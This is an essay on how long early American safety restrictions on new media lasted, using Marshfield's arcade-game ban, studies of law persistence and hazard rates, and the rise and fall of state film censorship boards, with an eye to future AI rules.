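# How long early safety rules on new communication technologies last, and what their record suggests about AI rules

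## What it means for a safety rule to last

Governments have often restricted new communication technologies soon after the public adopted them, usually to protect children. American cities required police permits for films, counties banned the sale of crime comics to minors, Congress required licences for radio stations, and town councils set age limits for arcade games. Courts struck down some of these rules within a few years, but others lasted for decades, and some broadcasting rules are still in force. Legislatures are now writing safety rules for artificial intelligence, and these older rules are one of the few bases for guessing how long the new ones will last.

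An early restriction is a legal limit that a government places on a communication technology within its first decades of mass use, on the ground that the technology endangers its users or the public. Its durability is harder to measure than the number of years between its passage and its end, as the ban on coin-operated video games in Marshfield, Massachusetts, illustrates.

In 1981 Marshfield, a seaside town southeast of Boston, had about 11,000 residents and perhaps 60 or 70 coin-operated games, though press counts ranged from 35 to 200. In June 1982 the selectmen, the town's elected executive board, proposed allowing a few machines in restaurants and bars under annual licences. Residents at the town meeting voted 191 to 19 to ban the games outright instead, according to *The Town that Sent Pac-Man Packing* (2014), on the arcade-history blog All in Color for a Quarter. Thomas R. Jackson,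 the retired narcotics agent who proposed the ban, argued that the games were addictive, that children skipped school to play them, and that there was gambling and drug activity where unsupervised teenagers gathered, according to a 1983 newspaper report quoted in Engadget's *Massachusetts town lifts 32-year ban on arcade games* (2014).

Marshfield's by-law banned every "mechanical or electronic automatic amusement device" outside private homes, exempted jukeboxes, pool, billiards and bowling, and set a fine of $200 for each offence. Nine merchants sued, but the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, the state's highest court, ruled for the town in June 1983 in *Marshfield Family Skateland, Inc. v. Marshfield*. A US Supreme Court justice delayed the removal of the machines that July, but the full Court declined to hear the case in November, and trucks carried the games away in December.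 Voters refused to lift the ban in 1994 and 2011, then lifted it in 2014 by 203 votes to 175.

### Three measures of durability

A rule is on the books from the day it becomes law until someone formally removes it. By that measure, the Marshfield ban lasted 32 years. This is the easiest measure because by-laws and statutes are dated.

A rule is enforced while officials act on it, or would act if they caught a breach. The Marshfield merchants kept their machines running for about eighteen months after the vote. They first ignored the building inspector's notices, then relied on the town's promise to hold off, and then on a court order that lasted through the appeal. Enforcement seems to have held after December 1983. Venus II, Inc. was among the businesses that lost in 1983, and CBS News reported in *Marshfield Voters Keep Long Standing Video Game Ban* that the owner of the Venus II Restaurant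 was still asking for games for his customers in 2011.

A rule is effective while it changes what people do in the way its makers wanted. The ban clearly removed the machines from Marshfield's bars and shops, but its effect on children is much more doubtful. The by-law exempted play at home, and The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Pac-Man Perils* put the number of American homes with equipment for it in the same period at some 15 million. Worries about gambling had helped to pass the ban, yet by 2011 the town's bars and some of its shops offered Keno, a lottery-style numbers game that state law allowed. By 2014 coin-operated games had become rare nearly everywhere, so Marshfield would probably have lost most of its machines without the by-law. The rule was on the books for 32 years and enforced for about 30, but it may have kept children away from video games for almost none of that time.

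A rule can also work for years without enforcement. A shopkeeper who is unsure what a law forbids may remove any stock that might be illegal, even though no inspector has ever visited. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

The reasons for a rule can also change while its text stays the same. In 2011 Patricia Reilly, the chair of Marshfield's selectmen, attributed the original vote to "hysteria" about children stealing money from their parents to play, according to InterGame's *arcade game ban could be lifted*. Residents who still supported the ban that year talked to CBS News about the character of a coastal town. The majority that kept the ban did so partly for reasons that had little to do with child safety.

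Marshfield is famous because its ban lasted, so it is a poor guide to the typical case. In April 1982 a spokesman for the amusement-machine industry told Education Week (1982) that cities in every state except possibly Hawaii had passed ordinances on the games, from age limits and caps on the number of machines to heavy licence fees and outright bans. Other communities dropped their restrictions over the following years. Most of those ordinances got little national press coverage, so anyone who reasons only from the remembered rules will overestimate how long early restrictions lasted.

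### How a rule ends

Rules on new media have ended in five ways, and the same rule can go through more than one of them.

- A court strikes the rule down. California's ban on selling violent video games to minors never took hold, because the trial court prevented its enforcement, as the case archive Oyez (2010) records, and the Supreme Court ruled against the state in 2011.
- The body that made the rule repeals it. In 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, adopted the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to present contrasting views on controversial public issues. The FCC itself dropped it in 1987.
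- Another law replaces it. Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927 and put the Communications Act in its place in 1934; both dates are in the American Historical Association's *Chronology of the History of US Communications Regulation* (2024). Here the count depends on what one is counting, since the 1927 statute died young but its requirement that stations treat political candidates equally passed into the new one.
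- An industry code displaces it. City boards once decided which films were fit for local audiences. Hollywood's trade association wrote a production code in the early 1930s and introduced age ratings in the late 1960s, and the ratings now do much of the work that the boards used to do. The boards had also lost ground in court by then, so the code cannot take all the credit.
- Officials leave it dormant, which means that it stays in force on paper, nobody enforces it, and somebody could revive it. Marshfield had a rule of this kind before the famous one. In November 1981 the town's lawyer advised that a zoning by-law of 1972 already prohibited commercial coin-operated machines in every district. The town had been licensing them all the same. The next summer the building inspector began sending out violation notices under the old by-law. The merchants disputed that it covered their machines,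 and the court never had to decide.

Dormancy is the awkward member of the list, because it may not be an end at all.

### Durability and legal fragility

Legal fragility is the likelihood that a court would block or annul a rule if someone challenged it. Fragile rules tend not to last when they have a rich opponent, but they can stand for decades if nobody with a reason to sue does so. Durability also depends on legislatures, which can repeal a rule in a single session even if any court would uphold it.

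The Marshfield ban had a firm legal basis in 1983 because the judges found that the games shown to them, including Ms. Pac-Man and Donkey Kong, were "only technologically advanced pinball machines" and so were not speech. They allowed that later games might be different. Later rulings weakened that basis. A federal appeals court ruled against an Indianapolis law on children and arcade games in 2001, and ten years later the Supreme Court held that video games are speech. The ban might still have survived a new case, since it treated pinball and Pac-Man alike whatever they depicted, but nobody seems to have brought one. Nine businesses had machines earning money in 1982, but by 2014 there was little left to sue over. GamesIndustry.biz's *Massachusetts town lifts arcade game ban* notes that the proposal that ended the ban came from a resident, not a trade group.

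The Supreme Court upheld the Fairness Doctrine in 1969, but the FCC abandoned it eighteen years later because the agency no longer wanted it. So forecasting how long a rule will last requires knowing who would pay to challenge it in court and whether its makers will continue to want it, as well as how judges would rule.

### The legal ideas behind the cases

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging freedom of speech or the press. It binds federal, state and local government but not private companies, so a cinema chain may refuse a film that a city could not ban. Courts have to decide whether a new medium counts as speech, and at first they have tended to decide that it does not. The Supreme Court called film "a business pure and simple" in 1915 and reversed itself only in 1952, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The First Amendment beyond the Printed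 Page*. In 1982 a federal court classed video games with pinball, chess and baseball, according to the Free Speech Center, a First Amendment research centre at Middle Tennessee State University. Restrictions on a new medium may therefore be most likely to survive in court in the years just after it appears.

A content-based rule applies to speech because of its subject or message. A limit on the volume of every concert in a city park is content-neutral, while a ban on only protest songs there is content-based. American courts presume that content-based rules are unconstitutional, partly because a government can use them to suppress opinions it dislikes. The Marshfield by-law was content-neutral, and California's law on violent games was content-based.

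The distinction matters because it usually decides how strictly a court will review the rule. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for content-based rules, the government must prove that its rule serves a compelling public interest and that no less restrictive rule would work. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) describes this as a standard that governments rarely meet. Protecting children counts as a compelling interest, so governments more often lose because the rule fits its aim poorly or because they lack evidence of real harm. Under intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for content-neutral rules, the government must show a substantial interest and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary. A rule that does not affect speech faces only the rational-basis test, which almost any sensible reason satisfies.

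The Marshfield case shows that a rule's survival can depend on which test the court applies. The town's stated troubles came mostly in summer, when young visitors crowded the beaches, and the court accepted that a summer-only ban would have been narrower. That did not matter under the rational-basis test, but under strict scrutiny the ban would have failed if a narrower rule worked equally well. The choice of test is not always obvious in advance. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with sexual material, and upheld it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*.

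A prior restraint requires people to get official permission before they publish or show something. The standard example is a film board that must approve each picture before a cinema can screen it. Courts are more suspicious of such schemes than of punishment after the fact, because the drafters of the Bill of Rights had England's old licensing of printers in mind. An ordinary business licence, such as a health permit for a theatre, does not raise the same concern.

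A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if its wording lets officials punish whomever they like. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime for people to gather on a pavement and behave in a way "annoying" to passers-by. People differ in what annoys them, so nobody could know in advance how to obey.

A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops officials from enforcing a rule during the lawsuit over it. A judge grants one early, based on a provisional view of who is likely to win, and a final judgment can undo it. Indianapolis passed its arcade law in 2000 but could hardly enforce it while the case went through the courts, the trade site Highway Games reported. Such a law is on the books but has no force, which is another reason to keep the measures separate. In Marshfield, by contrast, the order protecting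 the merchants only delayed the ban by some months before it took effect.

Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law where the two conflict or where Congress has reserved a subject for itself. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and challengers have invoked it against state social media laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). State law can similarly displace town rules. The Marshfield merchants argued that the Massachusetts statute on licensing amusement machines prevented towns from banning them. They lost because the court required clear evidence that the legislature had meant to stop towns from acting, and found none.

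### Four media and their first restrictions

Film dates from the late 1890s and became cheap mass entertainment with the storefront cinemas of about 1905. Chicago began to require a police permit for each film in 1907, and by 1920 more than ninety American cities had review boards. Comic books found a mass readership in the late 1930s, after Superman first appeared in 1938, and a wave of local bans on selling crime comics to minors came in 1948. Regular radio broadcasting began in 1920 and the Radio Act followed in 1927, so a licensing system was already in place when television reached most homes in the 1950s. Video games became big business in the late 1970s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Play Becomes Profitable*, and a rush of local ordinances followed in 1981 and 1982. But Mesquite, a suburb of Dallas, had barred unaccompanied under-17s from coin-operated games since 1973,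 several years before the video arcade boom, as Education Week reported in *Court To Rule on Age-Limit Law for Video-Game Parlors* (1981).

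## How long ordinary laws last

Many ordinary American laws last longer than the 32 years that a ban on arcade games stood. To judge whether safety rules on new media are unusually short-lived, we need a reference class, the set of past cases used to set a forecast's starting odds. For ordinary laws, the best evidence comes from state referendums and acts of Congress.

### What happens after a close vote

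Popular laws are more likely than unpopular ones both to pass and to survive, so counting surviving laws doesn't separate the effect of passage from the effect of popularity. Zach Freitas-Groff, then a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, separated the two by tracing the later history of more than 800 US state policies that voters had decided in close referendums since 1900, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). A referendum counted as close if the result fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%.

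His method is a regression discontinuity design. A measure that wins 50.4% of the vote has about as much support as one that wins 49.6%, and the difference may come down to something as minor as rain on polling day, but only the first becomes law. He fits one trend line to the narrow winners and another to the narrow losers, then measures the jump between the lines at the threshold. Nothing else about the measures should change abruptly there, so the jump is an estimate of the effect of becoming law.

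Zach Freitas-Groff found that a century after the vote, just under 80% of policies that narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The gap was at least as wide after 20 and 40 years, and smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern (Stanford IRiSS, *Zach Freitas-Groff*).

The day after the vote, every proposal that passed is in place and none that failed is, a gap of 100 percentage points. Over the next hundred years the gap shrinks by about 60 points. Only about 20 of those points come from repeals, and the other 40 come from failed proposals that passed on a later attempt. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found the same pattern of repeated attempts in local votes on land conservation. Municipalities where a measure barely failed went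 on to hold an average of about 0.5 more referendums than those where one barely passed.

Very little predicted which policies would persist. Freitas-Groff found that persistence barely differed by topic, political leaning, importance on a five-point scale or officially forecast cost. It was somewhat lower for measures that drew heavy news coverage before the election season and for those that directly affected many people. It also seemed lower where a policy left room for negotiation, since a failed tax or a failed bill in Congress often came back in a weaker form. Media rules may persist somewhat less than the average policy in his sample, because the scares over crime comics and arcade games drew national attention, even if most of the individual ordinances did not.

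He attributes this to fading attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then returns to normal. Few people care enough afterwards to reopen the question, whichever way the vote went. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds in response to a policy or that adopting a policy built support for it.

The century figure rests on the oldest part of the sample, because only votes from before the mid-1920s can have a hundred-year record. Freitas-Groff also counted a policy as in place if some version of it was in force. By that standard, the Radio Act's equal-treatment rule outlasted the Act itself. Close votes might be a poor guide to lopsided ones like Marshfield's 191 to 19. Freitas-Groff checked this with states that require a supermajority, where the contested measures had support well above half. Persistence there looked much the same,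 although the estimates were noisy.

### Repeal and amendment in Congress

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major repeals of federal statutes between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. The government keeps no list of repeals, so they searched old newspapers and reference works (their summary in LegBranch, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*). They then studied how long laws last using survival analysis, a technique epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with a disease.

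Party politics mattered most in their model. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority, and each condition strengthened the other's effect. The model implies that an increase of one standard deviation in party unity roughly tripled the probability of repeal for the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, but made no difference for a majority that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

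Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* finds that a law is most likely to be repealed in the ten years after it passes, and much less likely after that. Old laws are sometimes repealed too. The Republican Congresses of 1995 to 2000 repealed the national speed limit, the main federal cash welfare programme and the Glass–Steagall Act, which had separated commercial from investment banking, and all three were more than twenty years old. Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act in 1989, a year after passing it (Econlib, *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*).

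Ragusa explains this hardening differently from Freitas-Groff. People who benefit from a new law organise to defend it. The party that passed the law resists repeal to protect its reputation and deny its rival a victory. Legislators also have little room to trade votes on a repeal bill, because the only alternative to the existing law is the situation before it.

On Ragusa's account, a ban on arcade games should become entrenched more slowly than a broadcasting licence, because the ban benefits nobody and gives merchants a reason to fight it, while the licence has a holder who wants to keep it. On Freitas-Groff's account, even a ban that benefits nobody can last for decades once most people have stopped thinking about it, which is roughly what happened in Marshfield.

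Even major campaigns for repeal usually fail. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identified three major campaigns to repeal domestic measures since 1900, partly by counting newspaper articles that mentioned both Congress and repeal. Only the campaign against Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, succeeded, fourteen years after the states ratified the ban. The Democrats' platforms called nine times between 1948 and 1980 for the full or partial repeal of the Taft–Hartley Act, a labour law that unions disliked, but the clause they most wanted to remove is still law. The Republican campaign against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, failed in 2017, though Congress did cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. A count of repeals therefore misses some of the ways legislators can undo a law.

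In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) examined why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passage and leaves others alone for years. Laws lasted longer without amendment if one party controlled both Congress and the White House when they were enacted, and if the House and Senate were ideologically close. Later politics and the actions of the courts also affected how likely a law was to be amended. According to a summary of their follow-up project in the research-grant database Grantome, simple, uncontroversial laws lasted longer, and laws that were both divisive and complex were more likely to end up in court. The same summary notes that people who expect a law to change soon have little reason to spend money on obeying it. A law with a short expected life may therefore have little effect even while it is in force.

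In her doctoral work at the University of Texas, *The roots of legislative durability* (2016), Michelle Whyman used the United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, to record how long each of 268,935 provisions from 1789 to 2012 lasted. She analyzed the records with logistic and duration analysis, statistical methods that estimate whether and how long something survives. The most durable provisions had gone through lengthy deliberation, usually in several committees, and had not come to a vote in the last moments of a session. She concluded that diverse information, deliberation and substantive compromise make laws last.

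That finding seems to conflict with Maltzman and Shipan, who found that laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than laws from unified ones. The findings may differ partly because of what the studies measured, since an amendment can change a law while leaving most of its provisions alone. A united majority can also take its time over a bill. Neither study is enough to conclude that broad agreement by itself makes a rule last. Rules made in haste can last too, as Marshfield's vote at a single town meeting shows.

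### Turning survival into a yearly risk

A hazard rate is the chance that a rule in force at the start of a year ends during that year. If the rate *h* stays constant, the share of rules still in force after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. About 80% of Freitas-Groff's narrow winners survive 100 years, so (1 − *h*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.80 and *h* is about 0.0022. On average, 0.22% of the remaining laws end each year, or roughly one in 450.

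Rates of 2% and 20% sound like modest steps up from there, but they produce very different histories.

| Hazard rate | Alive after 10 years | Alive after 50 years | Time until half have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% a year | 98% | 89% | about 310 years |
| 2% a year | 82% | 36% | about 34 years |
| 20% a year | 11% | about 1 in 70,000 | about 3 years |

A single long-lived rule like Marshfield's ban reveals little about how quickly rules end. If 2% of the remaining rules ended each year, slightly more than half would last 32 years, but at 20% a year only about one in 1,300 would. Even at the higher rate, if American towns had passed 1,300 ordinances like Marshfield's, one should have lasted that long, and reporters would have written about that one.

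The 0.22% figure is an average over a century and probably understates the risk in the early years. If laws faced a hypothetical risk of 1.5% a year for their first decade and 0.08% a year afterwards, about 80% would still reach their hundredth year, but 14% would be gone within ten years, compared with 2% under a constant rate. Ragusa's finding about the first decade suggests that the real pattern is roughly like this. The 0.22% figure also leaves out repeals that were later reversed, because a restored policy counts as in place.

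### How far the odds carry over to media rules

Referendums are an imperfect stand-in for regulations. Repealing a statute takes a new vote of the legislature or the public, and in California legislators generally can't amend a voters' initiative without going back to the voters. An agency can often withdraw its own rule much more easily, as the FCC did with the Fairness Doctrine. Freitas-Groff guesses that federal regulations would show a broadly similar pattern, except that a regulation that failed at first would be more likely to come back in a weaker form. His data also cover statewide votes, whereas cities and counties imposed many of the early restrictions on films, comics and arcade games.

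A law can also remain in place without being enforced. Ho, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Code Rot*, describe how obsolete and unenforceable provisions pile up in legal codes because legislators gain more from passing new laws than from repealing old ones. The Federal Reserve must still report to Congress every year on a programme of presidential one-dollar coins that ended by 2016, and for more than a decade it has recommended abolishing the requirement. San Francisco's code still contains rules for a redevelopment agency, although California abolished such agencies in 2012. Legislators do repeal some obsolete laws. When Freitas-Groff excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, the measured effect of passing a referendum grew, because states had often repealed those policies. Even so, statutory histories mainly measure how long laws stay on the books, so the figure of just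 under 80% is best read as an upper limit on the share of policies that officials were still enforcing.

The samples are weakest on the risk of a court annulling a law, which is the most important risk for rules about speech. Many laws on tax or land conservation raise no First Amendment question. A count based on the text of a code can also miss court rulings, since annulled provisions usually stay in the code. Supreme Court decisions, rather than a repeal by Congress, left many provisions of the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, which restricted political spending, without legal effect, as Ho and colleagues note.

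Suppose courts annul half of all rules of some kind within five years, and the other half then face only the ordinary risk of 0.22% a year. About 45% of the rules would survive fifty years. A constant risk of 1.6% a year would give the same fifty-year total, but with 92% of the rules surviving the first five years instead of about half. Anyone applying ordinary odds to media rules or AI safety rules therefore has to estimate the risk from courts separately.

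Repealing a policy in one state doesn't remove it in others, but a Supreme Court ruling can undermine every similar law in the country. Such a ruling can come long after the laws pass. American film censors had worked for decades before the Court began ruling against them.

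## Prior restraint and the end of American film censorship

By 1922 six American states had film censorship boards, and all six were still operating in 1952. That year the Supreme Court ruled that films were speech, and by 1968 five of the boards had closed. The boards' laws had stayed broadly the same, but the ruling meant they could be challenged on free-speech grounds, which had never applied to film before.

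### What a board did to a film

Shortly before Chicago passed its film permit ordinance in 1907, a film about a notorious murder trial drew audiences full of schoolgirls in the city, according to the legal historian Lawrence Friedman's *Freedom of Expression and the Age of the Silver Screen* (Harvard Journal of Sports & Entertainment Law, 2024). The police chief refused permits for two films, *The James Boys* and *Night Riders*, and the operators of some five- and ten-cent theatres sued. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled against them in 1909. The judges reasoned that cheap theatres drew children and people of limited means, whose "age, education, and situation in life" entitled them to protection. They did not mention freedom of speech.

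Pennsylvania passed the first state film censorship law in 1911. Ohio and Kansas followed in 1913, Maryland in 1916, New York in 1921 and Virginia in 1922. Motion Picture Classic (1930), a fan magazine, put the population of the six states at more than thirty million, about a quarter of the country.

The process is easiest to follow in Kansas, because *Movie Censorship in Kansas* (Warner, 1988) draws on the censorship board's own papers. Distributors had to submit every film to the board before any cinema showed it and pay an examination fee, at first $2 a reel. Under a 1917 law, the governor appointed the board's three members. They watched each film, and two votes were enough to approve it, reject it, or order the distributor to remove particular scenes or words. In June 1940, the board ordered Columbia Pictures to cut a close-up of a maid sitting astride Buster Keaton's neck from one of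 his comedies (order reprinted in Feighny, *The First Amendment Follies*, 2019). Approved films showed the board's certificate on screen in their first few feet. Anyone who showed an unapproved film risked a fine of up to $25 for a first offence and $100 to $500 for each later one, or thirty days in jail.

A distributor who objected could ask the board to watch the film again with a representative in the room, and then go to the county court. Under the 1913 law, appeals had gone to the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state, sitting together. Governor Arthur Capper wrote in 1916 that he had ignored this duty because watching the films would have taken most of the three men's time.

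Between April 1915 and January 1917, Kansas collected $35,295 in film inspection fees and spent $11,018 on the work. When the state went to court to make its superintendent of public instruction hand the fees to the treasurer, several film companies asked for their money back, arguing that the inspection had become a tax. The state's highest court ruled that the money belonged in the treasury. Because the fees covered the board's costs, legislators had no budgetary reason to close it, and its chairman used that point to argue against repeal in the late 1950s.

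Film censors did much more than protect children. Kansas censors cut a senator's newsreel speech against enlarging the Supreme Court, and Memphis banned a comedy that showed black and white children in school together. Chief Justice Earl Warren listed these and dozens of other examples in a 1961 dissent. According to the historian Douglas Smith, quoted by the Zinn Education Project, Virginia's all-white board suppressed portrayals of black people that didn't fit its members' stereotypes.

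### Film as a business

In 1913, Mutual Film, a distributor that sold about 56 prints a week in Ohio, sued to block the state's film censorship law, under which a board was to approve only films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". New films opened in every theatre on the same day and lost rental value as they aged. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of its case, the company complained about the fee and argued that the board could not examine films fast enough for the company to stay in business.

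The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). Justice Joseph McKenna conceded that films could be "mediums of thought", but said the same was true of the theatre and the circus, which cities had long licensed without being thought to suppress opinion. The Court held that film exhibition was a business run for profit and that the Ohio constitution did not protect it as part of the press. It also considered films capable of evil, all the more so because they were attractive and because children watched them alongside adults. The company objected that words like "moral" and "harmless" left everything to the censor's whim. McKenna answered that such words "get precision from the sense and experience of men".

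In 1915 the Court ruled only on the free-speech clause of Ohio's constitution. It had not yet held that the First Amendment's speech protections bound the states, and Mutual had dropped its First Amendment claim on appeal. Courts nevertheless treated the ruling as settling that films lacked free-speech protection. In 1922 a New York court refused to give newsreels the freedom that newspapers had. It reasoned that a library posed no danger to "children and the illiterate", but that anyone could follow a film.

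### What had changed by 1952

In 1925 the Supreme Court began to hold that the states, like the federal government, must respect freedom of speech and the press. In 1931, in *Near v. Minnesota*, it struck down a law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers, and it called the prevention of prior restraints a major purpose of the First Amendment. In a 1948 case about magazines, the Court declined to distinguish information from entertainment, since people can learn a doctrine from a story. The same year, in an antitrust case against the film studios, it remarked that films were part of the press. The remark did not affect the result, but lawyers could see from it what the justices now thought.

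Film had also changed. The justices who decided *Mutual Film* had seen only silent pictures, and talking pictures arrived in 1926. The historian Laura Wittern-Keller argues in the University at Albany's *'You Can't Show That!'* that the Second World War then created a demand for realism, including darker themes and more candid foreign films.

One of those foreign films was *The Miracle*, an Italian short about a peasant woman who believes that the stranger who made her pregnant was Saint Joseph. New York's censors licensed it in November 1950, and it ran in a Manhattan cinema for about eight weeks. The state's Board of Regents, which supervised the censors, received hundreds of letters for and against it. The Regents watched the film and found it "sacrilegious", which was one of the statutory grounds for refusing a licence. They had the licence withdrawn, and the distributor sued.

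In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court answered McKenna's points in turn. Books and newspapers are also sold for profit, and they are still protected. A film that entertains can still shape opinion. If films had a special capacity for evil, that might affect how far a state could control them, but it could not justify "substantially unbridled censorship". The Court said it no longer adhered to the parts of *Mutual Film* that conflicted with these views.

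Once the First Amendment covered film, New York's licensing system became a prior restraint, and the state had to show that its case was exceptional but could not. A censor enforcing the ban on "sacrilegious" films would have to choose among competing religious views, and the Court thought he would inevitably favour the most powerful ones.

### Why the boards outlived the ruling

The Court decided only that a state could not ban a film as sacrilegious. It expressly left open whether a state could license films under a clearly drafted law against obscenity. Each censorship board could therefore remove the word "sacrilegious" from its standards and keep enforcing the rest, which opponents had to challenge one by one. Kansas's attorney general, Harold Fatzer, advised the state's censors that their statute was safe because it did not mention sacrilege, and they dropped one line from their internal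 rules.

The Court ruled the same way in the next few cases. In 1952 it reversed a Texas city's ban on a film that its censors thought "prejudicial to the best interests" of the public. In 1954 it reversed a New York ban on an "immoral" film and an Ohio ban on a "harmful" one. In October 1955, in *Holmby Productions, Inc. v. Vaughn*, it reversed Kansas's ban on *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy whose heroine uses words like "virgin" and "seduce". Its opinion contained only the words "Judgment reversed" and citations to two earlier cases. The Kansas board tightened its definition of obscenity and continued reviewing films.

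The Times Film company tried to end case-by-case fights over film censorship by challenging the licensing requirement itself. It applied to Chicago for a permit to show *Don Juan* and paid the fee, but refused to let the censors see the film. In *Times Film Corp. v. City of Chicago* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the city by five votes to four. Justice Tom Clark, who had also written the *Burstyn* opinion, framed the question as whether a distributor had an absolute right to show a film at least once, whatever its content. The Court had already held that obscenity was unprotected, so he thought a city did not always have to wait until a film had been shown before acting. He did not consider whether Chicago's standards or procedures were lawful, because the company had not challenged them.

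Warren, writing for the four dissenters, thought Clark should have asked whether a city could make every exhibitor submit every film to an official. Chicago's six censors watched films without hearing from the distributor, and the only appeal within the city was to the mayor. An exhibitor who showed a film without a permit could be fined for each day of the run, even if the Constitution protected the film. Warren noted that between 1952 and 1960 the state courts had never upheld Chicago's censor when an exhibitor appealed. But distributors seldom found an appeal worth the trouble. Chicago refused *The Miracle* a permit, and although the film won its case five years later, it never played there.

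Meanwhile, the boards were losing power in ways not reflected in statute. In 1962 the Kansas censors demanded several cuts to the Italian film *Boccaccio '70*. Ephraim London, the lawyer who had argued the *Miracle* case, replied that one of the phrases they objected to echoed the Book of Ezekiel and that one actress's "bobbling" was unavoidable when she ran. After two rounds of letters, the board asked only that two brief shots be removed. By this time it was passing films it would have banned ten years earlier, and Kansans who wrote to complain about them sometimes asked whether the board still existed.

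### The safeguards in Freedman

A Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman found the weak point that *Times Film* had left. He showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, although Maryland admitted that it would have approved the film, and he appealed against his conviction. He accepted that a state might sometimes require advance submission. His objection was to Maryland's procedure, which could suppress lawful films because the courts came in too late. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) agreed, and held that a state could require exhibitors to submit films in advance only under three safeguards:

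- The censor must prove that the film is speech the Constitution does not protect. The exhibitor need not prove that it is protected.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any ban before a judge rules must be as brief as possible and must only preserve the existing state of affairs.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's law met none of these requirements. An exhibitor had to sue, the film could not be shown during the case, and the law set no deadline for the board. In the one reported case that gave dates, the first court ruling took four months and the distributor's final victory took six. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case. Justice Brennan, who wrote the opinion, saw, as Warren had, that a distributor who could show a film in most of the country had little reason to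 go to court over one state.

Justice William Douglas pointed out in a concurring opinion that Chicago's system had none of the safeguards either. Four years after upholding film licensing, the Court had in effect made most existing versions of it unlawful.

Maryland rewrote its law to include the safeguards and kept its board until 1981. The Kansas board instead wrote deadlines into its own rules in April 1965, without changing the law. That autumn Columbia Pictures brought two unsubmitted films into the state as a test, and most of the large studios told the board that they would stop submitting films. In July 1966 the Kansas Supreme Court held that an agency could not repair a defective statute by making rules. Fatzer, the former attorney general who had defended the board in the 1950s, wrote the opinion and added that the legislature could write the safeguards into the law if it wished.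 Legislators instead stopped the board's funding, and the governor gave it sixty days to wind up. The statute remained on the books, dormant, until its repeal in 1968.

### How the six boards ended

The dates below are from Wikipedia's *Film censorship in the United States*, which counts from the year a board began work. That could be later than the year the law passed, as in Pennsylvania, where it was three years later.

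| State | Start | End | Lifespan | Cause of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 1914 | 1956 | 42 years | State supreme court struck down the law |
| Pennsylvania, second board | 1959 | 1961 | 2 years | State supreme court struck down the replacement law |
| Ohio | 1914 | 1955 | 41 years | Court defeats after *Burstyn* |
| Kansas | 1915 | 1966 | 51 years | State supreme court applied *Freedman*; legislature stopped the funding |
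| Maryland | 1916 | 1981 | 65 years | Legislature let the board lapse |
| New York | 1921 | 1965 | 44 years | Law lacked the *Freedman* safeguards |
| Virginia | 1922 | 1968 | 46 years | Law lacked the *Freedman* safeguards |

The six original boards had a median lifespan of 45 years, but their closure rate rose sharply after *Burstyn*. By 1952 they had operated for a combined 210 years and none had closed. This is roughly in line with the rate for ordinary laws, 0.22% a year, which predicts about half a closure over that time. After *Burstyn* the boards operated for another 79 years combined and all six closed, a hazard rate of 7.6% a year, more than thirty times the rate for ordinary laws. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, but a change this large is hard to attribute to chance.

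The table also leaves out the weakest schemes. Connecticut briefly allowed censorship under a tax law that it repealed in 1927, and Louisiana created a board that apparently never functioned. Counting only established boards makes film censorship look a little more durable than it was.

City censorship tended to fade without a formal end. One count in 1939 found 79 municipalities with film ordinances. By the time of *Freedman*, the American Civil Liberties Union could name only four cities with active systems like Maryland's: Chicago, Detroit, Fort Worth and Providence. Of 39 other local laws, it listed 28 as inactive. *Comparing Regulatory Models* (Jacobs, 1996) found that by 1972 only one state board and a handful of local ones remained.

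### Were the boards dying anyway?

Kansas provides the best evidence that film censorship had lost public and political support before the courts ended it. In April 1955, six months before the Supreme Court ruled on *The Moon Is Blue*, the governor signed a bill abolishing the state's censorship board. The head of the studios' trade association hoped that other states would follow, according to Motion Picture Herald's *Kansas Abolishes Board of Censors, U.S. Oldest* (1955). But legislators had attached the repeal to a bill about motor vehicles, and the state's highest court struck it down because the Kansas constitution allowed only one subject per bill. The board lasted another eleven years.

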